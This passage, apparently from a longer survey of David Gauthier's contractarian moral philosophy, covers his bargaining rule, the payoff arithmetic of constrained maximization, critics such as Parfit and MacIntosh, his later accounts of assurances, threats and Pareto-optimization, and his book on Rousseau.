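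Lehning points out in *Right Constraints?* that rights are therefore the basis of Gauthier's bargain and not something the bargainers agree on. To that extent the theory is not contractarian. The theory also needs the proviso to establish the property rights that the market depends on, but *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that the proviso instead gives people wide liberties to use physical things and few rights to stop others from interfering. For example, if Ruth leaves her orchard unguarded and Tom picks apples that she would have let rot, it is hard to see how he makes her worse off than she would have been without him.

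### The bargain

Suppose that A and B can run a joint venture that yields 100, while A alone would make 20 and B alone would make 10. Neither will accept less than she could make alone, so A can claim at most 90 and B at most 80. If both claim the maximum, their claims total 170, which is more than the venture yields, so at least one of them must make a concession.

Gauthier measured each concession as a share of what the person stood to gain. A stands to gain 70, the difference between her claim of 90 and the 20 she would make alone. B also stands to gain 70. If A received 62 and B received 38, A would give up 28 of her 70, or 40%, and B would give up 42 of hers, or 60%. B could object that another division would make the largest proportional concession smaller. Minimax relative concession is the rule that this largest concession should be as small as possible. Here, each concedes half,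 so A receives 55 and B receives 45.

Gauthier used proportions because he did not want to assume that anyone can compare A's satisfaction with B's. A proportion does not depend on the units, just as the point halfway between freezing and boiling is the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The same numbers show why the proviso matters. Suppose A makes 20 alone only because she steals 10 from B, and that without the theft she would make 10 and B 20. If the bargain starts from the figures without the theft, the rule gives A 45 and B 55. If it started from the figures with the theft, A would get 10 more from the venture because she had stolen, even if she never stole again.

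The bargain Gauthier described is hypothetical. He used it to test existing practices by asking whether ideally rational people would have accepted them when bargaining before society had given anyone an advantage. But an agreement that nobody made cannot bind people as a promise does, so he needed another reason for them to keep its terms.

### When constrained maximization pays

Gauthier's reason was that people disposed to keep fair terms with one another do better than people who are not. In the simplest case, everyone knows everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximizers then cooperate among themselves and get 2/3, while straightforward maximizers find no one who will cooperate with them and get 1/3.

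According to a rival argument, a straightforward maximizer must do at least as well, because defecting brings a better result whatever the others do. Gauthier replied that what the others do depends on one's disposition. Sobel examined these two competing arguments in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, nearly thirty years after he had drawn the table in Los Angeles.

Real people are at best translucent, which means that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. Gauthier's calculation for this case uses three quantities:

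- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained maximizer will exploit her.
- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone starts from 1/3, the payoff when both defect. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she cooperates with one of her own kind, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 when he exploits somebody. The expected payoffs are therefore:

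- Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constrained maximizers have a higher expected utility than straightforward maximizers when p/q exceeds (r + 1)/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q. The table gives two cases with r = 0.5 and p = 0.8.

| q | p/q | Constrained maximizer | Straightforward maximizer |
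|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The condition becomes harder to meet as cooperators become rarer. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, p must be more than eleven times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the disposition is advantageous only if more than a third of the population already has it. Gauthier claimed that a population of constrained maximizers would be stable, and compared this with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim about animals that return favours. The calculation supports Gauthier's claim if people can recognize one another's dispositions well enough, but it does not explain how cooperation became common enough to be advantageous.

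### Objections

Suppose Ruth is a constrained maximizer, and Tom has painted her kitchen because he could tell that she is. Gauthier held that it is still rational for her to carry his furniture on Sunday, though she gains nothing more by it, because the act expresses a disposition that was rational for her to have. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, contrasts this with the received theory that a choice is rational only if the choice itself maximizes the agent's expected utility.

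The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that counts against Gauthier's view. A man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that a robber's threats will have no effect on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational.

Gauthier argued in his defence that people should assess ways of choosing before single choices, since a person who assesses only single choices does worse by her own standard. That gives Ruth a good reason to become a constrained maximizer, but it does not settle what she has reason to do on Sunday if she finds she can still stay at home. MacIntosh's own solution was that rational people would change their preferences. If Ruth comes to care about keeping faith with Tom, she will most want to carry the furniture. This explains her act without a new theory of rationality, but she is then maximizing again,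 and Gauthier wanted morality to constrain people who would otherwise gain by defecting.

Other critics, among them Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Celeste Friend, doubted that people are translucent enough. According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's argument requires both that people be translucent and that everyone be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice. Gauthier had anticipated the objection that it would be better to pretend to be a cooperator than to be one. He replied that others may see through the pretence, that keeping it up may be too great a strain, and that cooperators have every reason to become better at detecting cheats.

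Cheats, however, have just as much reason to become better at hiding, and some people are gifted liars. If most straightforward maximizers can exploit a cooperator one time in five, but one of them can do it two times in five, he can expect 0.47 while the cooperators get 0.43. Gauthier admitted that pretence may sometimes be the rational policy. His argument therefore gives a reason to be moral only to people who are bad at deception, though they may well be the majority.

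Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the calculation to allow for cooperators who exploit each other by accident. He argued that even the refined version works only for a single newcomer joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, r depends on all their choices, so nobody can treat it as given.

Game theorists have objected to using the Prisoner's Dilemma as a tool for moral theory. In their usual interpretation, the payoffs already include everything that matters to the players, so anyone who rationally cooperates must have had different payoffs and was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, answers them by going back to the 1967 paper, where Gauthier used the dilemma only to model how a moral system can benefit everyone while requiring sacrifices. For that purpose,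 he did not need to show that cooperating is rational for each player. Kuhn's answer saves the dilemma for moral theory but not the argument of 1986, for which Gauthier did need to show this. Gauthier later came to think that he had started from the wrong game.

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, compares constrained maximization with work on a simpler problem. Two players win a large prize if both choose heads, a small one if both choose tails, and nothing if they fail to match. Heads is a player's best choice only if she expects the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position, so heads is less obvious than it looks. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson thought that players need something beyond ordinary individual reasoning to settle on heads. Gauthier denied this in 1975, but Sugden finds significant similarities between constrained maximization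 and Hodgson's approach. The comparison makes Gauthier's idea look less eccentric, although Ruth, unlike a player who chooses heads, is tempted to defect.

Even if Gauthier's argument succeeded, it would protect only those who have something to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on contractarianism discusses this difficulty in its section on disability and animals, and Annette Baier's concern for small children raises it too. A person who adds nothing to the joint product has no claim on it under minimax relative concession. The proviso still forbids others to profit by making her worse off, but it does not require anyone to help her.

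Gauthier accepted that a morality founded on mutual benefit leaves such people out. He did not think a moral theory had to preserve everything in ordinary morality, which he suspected of being "a ragbag of views". He could also point out that most people love their children, and that anyone who is healthy now may one day need care and so has a reason to agree to provide it. That reason does not cover care for people severely disabled from birth. Gauthier's bargainers know their own abilities, so they have no need to insure against being born disabled, as bargainers who did not know their abilities would want to do.

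## Revisions after 1986, and the book on Rousseau

Gauthier spent the years after *Morals by Agreement* answering its critics. By 1993 he had given up several of its main claims and no longer defended the book as a whole, but he remained a contractarian. He still held that a just society benefits all its members, and he kept both the Lockean proviso and the idea of an agreement among people who know their own abilities. His doubts concerned the underlying theory of rationality. In the 1990s he narrowed the range of commitments he thought a rational person would carry out, and in his last essays he gave up the view that rationality is fundamentally about maximizing.

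### Threats and assurances

In a 1984 essay, "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality", Gauthier had applied his theory to nuclear war. The problem arises for a government that wants above all to keep the number of deaths low, and whose enemy can tell what it really intends. Sincerely intending to retaliate makes an attack less likely, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliation only adds to the dead. According to *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991), Gauthier's solution is that the intention is rational because forming it has the best expected result, and that its rationality passes to the act. The government should therefore retaliate, even though nothing could be worse by its own values. Gauthier had used the same reasoning to argue that people should keep agreements, and some critics rejected that conclusion because of the one about retaliation.

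Ten years later he withdrew the defence of deterrence. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with an example of two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his reputation no longer matters to him. He is also a poor liar, and the neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return.

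If her help is worth 10 to him and returning it costs him 4, he ends up 6 better off than if he had harvested alone. If he breaks his word, he ends up 10 better off. But he cannot choose, as a single plan, to give a sincere assurance and then break it. If he knows that he will think it irrational to help her when the time comes, he cannot sincerely assure her that he will. She sees this and does not help him, so he gains nothing.

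One could reply that the agent should make himself irrational for a fortnight. But Gauthier thought that a way of deliberating is not rational if people do better by getting rid of it. He proposed judging ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the actions they make possible, such as giving an assurance that others believe.

Gauthier then had to decide which commitments bind. Not every sincere promise does, because a person who has promised to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that she needs the day to prepare for an important interview, may reasonably break the promise. But a promise can bind even if she could have made a better one. Suppose she offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If she felt free to keep her money on discovering this, no seller could trust her offers. Gauthier's test was to compare carrying out the commitment with never having made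 one. She is better off buying the object for $100 than making no deal, so she should pay. She would have been better off not promising to meet tomorrow, so she can do whatever is now best.

Gauthier applied the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar, who is very good at reading intentions, will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By eight o'clock the money is either in your account or not, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational. Gauthier thought it was rational, because you would still be far better off than if you had never formed the intention. He pointed out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer on the toxin, if that were the only way to convince the scholar,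 and that making up your mind is easier. That shows why you would want to be someone who drinks. But Kavka doubted that it could be rational to choose to drink at eight, and a person strapped to a couch has no choice to make then.

Gauthier reaches a different conclusion about threats. In his second farming story, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. The one nearer the road needs it in any case, so the other proposes to stop contributing. The first threatens to let the lane fall into ruin, and the other stops anyway. If ruining the lane would leave the first farmer 5 worse off than maintaining it alone, carrying out the threat would leave him 5 worse off than if he had never made it, so he should maintain the lane. By the time someone has to honour an assurance, it has usually worked, since the other person has already helped. But a threat has to be carried out only when it has failed,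 and the person who made it then knows that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked at the time.

The test also rules out some useful assurances. Suppose the farmer expects 5 if neither helps the other. If they help each other, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, an average of 6.4. The neighbour gets 9 if she doesn't help him, 10 if she helps and he returns the help, and nothing if she helps and he doesn't. A promise to help "if my luck is good" is worth only 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets by not helping, so she will insist on an unconditional promise. But he knows that if his luck is bad, he will have done worse than if he had promised nothing, and so will not help. He therefore cannot sincerely make the promise, and they both lose the gains from cooperating.

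Gauthier found a partial remedy in policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut prices may lose by retaliating today but still be better off than it would be without the policy, in which case retaliation passes the test. The table compares the cases, assuming that a policy of making threats has so far gained the agent 20.

| Commitment | No commitment | Carries it out | Does not | Verdict |
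|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return help worth 10 at a cost of 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 | Carry it out |
| Carry out a single failed threat at a cost of 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | Drop it |
| Carry out the same threat as part of the policy | 0 | 15 | 20 | Carry it out |

No policy can justify what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, a threat that, if carried out, would wipe out everything the policy had gained. A rational person cannot sincerely make such a threat even when it would probably succeed. Gauthier admitted that this too is a loss, and concluded that no theory could guarantee that a person's choices look best from every point in her life.

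In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh thinks that neither version of the theory works because of what he calls the reversion problem. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer already has the benefit that his intention to return the help was meant to secure. If the intention's effects made it rational to form, then by the same reasoning it is now rational to replace it with an intention to stay at home. The neighbour can foresee this, so she will not help. Gauthier once answered in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapse in this way does not deliberate in the way that would benefit her most. MacIntosh agrees, but argues that as long as her desires stay the same, she will keep finding grounds to let her commitments lapse. He concludes that she has to change what she wants, and that this would make threats rational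 as well as assurances.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks the test of comparing how someone fares with a commitment to how he would have fared had he never made it. Two people live on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. One day the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, the victim should refuse and die. On his revised view, the victim may hand over the coconut, because his disposition has turned out badly. But if the disposition had saved his life years before, he would still be better off than if he had never acquired it, and by the revised test he should again refuse and die.

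Gauthier's own $100 example undercuts the natural reply that the victim should have adopted a better policy, with an exception for bombs, since Gauthier used it to show that people must sometimes stick to commitments that were not the best available. If Gauthier counted only present and future benefits, the victim could save himself, but the farmer could also stay at home once his own crops were in. Parfit's example therefore damages the 1994 test more than the reversion problem does. Parfit takes the test exactly as Gauthier stated it, whereas MacIntosh's objection depends on letting the agent reconsider her intention at every moment, which Gauthier denied a rational person would do.

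### From maximizing to optimizing

Christopher Morris, in his comment on Leiter Reports, observed that the chapter on constrained maximization left important questions about rationality unanswered, and that few readers know the many essays in which Gauthier tried to answer them. *Rational Deliberation* (2022) collects these essays. It opens with defences of maximizing, goes on to Gauthier's growing doubts and his work on intention, and ends with his rejection of the maximizing theory.

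Hurley, in his review of *Rational Deliberation*, considers the last group the most important. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013) and "Achieving Pareto-Optimality", Gauthier argued that people can hardly be fully rational if they "leave on the table" benefits that some of them could have had without making the others worse off. (In game theory, "optimal" is short for "Pareto-optimal".) He now thought that where everyone's best reply to everyone else leads to a result that is worse for all, rational people would choose the actions that together make them all better off.

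In the Prisoner's Dilemma this means keeping silent, since mutual silence is the only outcome that both prisoners prefer to mutual confession. In *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization*, Browne (2017) describes the view as being that rational action should *sometimes* aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome. The old theory and the new one agree where best replies already lead to an optimal result, as in a perfect market.

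Often several outcomes are better for everyone, so people need a way to choose among them. Gauthier kept his bargaining rule but restated it in terms of gains, requiring the smallest proportional gain to be as large as possible. A person gains whatever she does not concede, so the restated rule gives the same division as before. He insisted on it less than he had in 1986, and allowed that another rule might do if its results were reasonably efficient and fair. He thought most existing societies were neither, because a male elite had arranged them so that it took most of the benefits.

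In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gauthier (2015) disagreed with the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held that each player should defect because defecting is better whatever the other does. Gauthier replied that both should cooperate, since each could expect more if they did. He concluded that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a dilemma and that it "exhibits the clash between two rival accounts of practical rationality".

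It is doubtful that this answers someone who cares only about her own advantage. Gauthier believed that it did, and in his introduction to the 2022 volume he repeated that two self-interested people would both do better by optimizing. They would, but each chooses only for himself, and Jack's own best choice is still to confess. In 1986 Gauthier could say that Zack's choice depends on what sort of person Jack is, and that is still his best argument when people can tell what sort of person the other is. When they cannot, the optimizing theory describes how people who already think of themselves as partners should choose, but it gives an egoist no reason to become a partner.

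Gauthier's other late essays suggest that he no longer needed to persuade the egoist on those terms. In "Friends, Reasons, and Morals" he compared morality with friendship. A true friend treats your being in trouble as a reason to help, without first working out what she will get from helping. Friendship makes people's lives better, but only if they do not act for the sake of that benefit. Gauthier thought promises work the same way. A person can ask whether friendship or morality is good for her, and she can equally ask, as a friend, whether she has been giving her own benefit too much weight. He now treated advantage as one of several sources of reasons, each of which could be criticized on the basis of the others.

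He went furthest in "Reason's End", where he called his position Kantian naturalism. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to people who have a certain aim, from categorical ones, which apply to people whatever they want. Gauthier had long accepted only the hypothetical kind. He now held that the terms on which rational people would voluntarily live together have categorical force for them, though only within a society of a certain form. Hurley thinks Gauthier could have gone further. Gauthier still tended to describe an action as a way of bringing about an outcome, which fits poorly with an ethics of friendship and fair dealing, and Hurley thinks Aristotle would have served him better here.

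### Hobbes again, and the 2011 conference

The companion volume contains twelve essays, two of them new. In one of these, "The True and Only Moral Philosophy", Gauthier returned to the Foole, who breaks covenants when doing so benefits him. Cohen, in his review of *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, describes two replies to the Foole. The first, which is close to Hobbes's own, is that people who keep covenants do better among themselves than people who break them. The Foole can accept this and still prefer to be the one cheat among honest people.

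In the second reply Gauthier relied on what he called normative primitives, considerations that justify other things and need no justification themselves. He had once thought that Hobbes had only one, the right of nature, but he now found others in the laws of nature. On this reading, people who make a covenant create reasons that do not reduce to advantage and that should override it. Gauthier now had an explanation of where such reasons come from, which he had lacked in 1963, nearly sixty years earlier. He left it to political theory to explain how institutions could get people to act on them.

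Cohen objects that the Foole then makes no mistake in reasoning. The Foole recognizes only reasons of benefit and draws the right conclusions from them. He is like a colour-blind person who is told that the traffic light is red, and he could fairly suspect Gauthier of seeing things that are not there. The objection is strong because Hobbes and the earlier Gauthier both set out to show that the Foole was wrong by his own standards. Cohen doubts that much depends on it, however, since a society can be stable without converting every Foole.

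The other new essay, "Authors and Actors", deals with punishment. In Gauthier's 1969 repair, the sovereign punishes Ruth by acting on Tom's right. As Cohen points out, Hobbes defined punishment as something only a public authority can inflict, so Tom has no right to punish Ruth in the state of nature. Gauthier now proposed that subjects authorize an institution of punishment. Ruth has good reason to want courts and prisons, and may still run when the constables come for her. This fits Hobbes better than the old repair, because her authorization no longer makes an exception for her own case.

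The volume ends with "A Society of Individuals", from a talk Gauthier gave in 2011 at a York University conference on the twenty-fifth anniversary of *Morals by Agreement*. He argued for a single standard of right on which people could agree while knowing their own capacities and interests, without Rawls's veil of ignorance. Cohen describes the result as a *modus vivendi*, a set of terms on which nearly everyone could live decently with everyone else. The qualification "nearly" is needed because foreigners, disabled people and animals may fall outside an agreement for mutual benefit, and Gauthier was still considering to whom justice applies. *Mind the Economy/ Justice 130*, a column in Il Sole 24 Ore, presents justice in Gauthier as a way of testing social practices more than a quality of people's intentions. That fits his account of institutions, but in the essay on friendship he also required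 the moral person to act from the right reasons.

For the same volume, Gauthier added a footnote to "The Best of Times", his essay from around 2000 celebrating liberal societies. He wrote that the essay "could not be written today" and mentioned the possibility of a scorched and polluted planet. Morris reported that Gauthier was dictating another paper when he died, but did not say what it was about.

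### *Rousseau: The Sentiment of Existence*

Gauthier's 2006 book on Rousseau has little to do with bargaining or payoffs. A reader who commented on Leiter Reports was surprised by how much its style differed from that of the book on Hobbes, and thought Gauthier had gone to the two philosophers for different things. In Hobbes he had looked for an argument that would show people why they should keep their agreements. In Rousseau he explored whether people who have come to depend on one another can ever be free again, a single question he followed through the political works, the novel-like treatise on education and the autobiographies.

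Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) begins with solitary people who have few needs and can meet them alone. Such a person's first feeling is that of being alive, which Rousseau called the sentiment of existence. In society people come to need one another's labour and, worse, one another's good opinion. They compare themselves with their neighbours and learn what they are from how others see them. The self becomes unstable because it changes with other people's opinions, on which the rich depend as much as the poor.

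Gauthier found in Rousseau three attempts to cure people's dependence on one another. The first is in *Emile* (1762), where a tutor brings up a boy to want only what he can get for himself. The second, in *The Social Contract* (also 1762), has citizens identify so fully with their community that in depending on it they depend only on themselves. Gauthier thought that both fail and that Rousseau half knew it. Both rely on someone else to make people independent. Emile, grown up and married, begs his tutor to stay and keep governing him, and in an unfinished sequel his marriage collapses. The citizens need a lawgiver of almost superhuman wisdom to remake them before they can govern themselves.

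The third attempt, in the *Confessions* and the *Reveries of the Solitary Walker*, is love. Two lovers might become so united that neither would feel limited by the other. Gauthier asked whether this was an illusion. Rousseau spent his last years largely alone, and in the *Reveries* he describes being happiest on an island in a Swiss lake, aware only of his own existence.

Gauthier's theory does not address the problem that Rousseau saw. In *Morals by Agreement*, people come to the bargain with their preferences already formed and take no interest in how well the others do. Rousseau's people acquire their strongest desires from living together, and they most want to stand higher than their neighbours. If Jack and Zack cared only about doing better than each other, mutual silence would be worth no more to them than mutual confession, since neither outcome would put one ahead of the other.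 They would gain nothing by cooperating, so they would have no reason to bargain.
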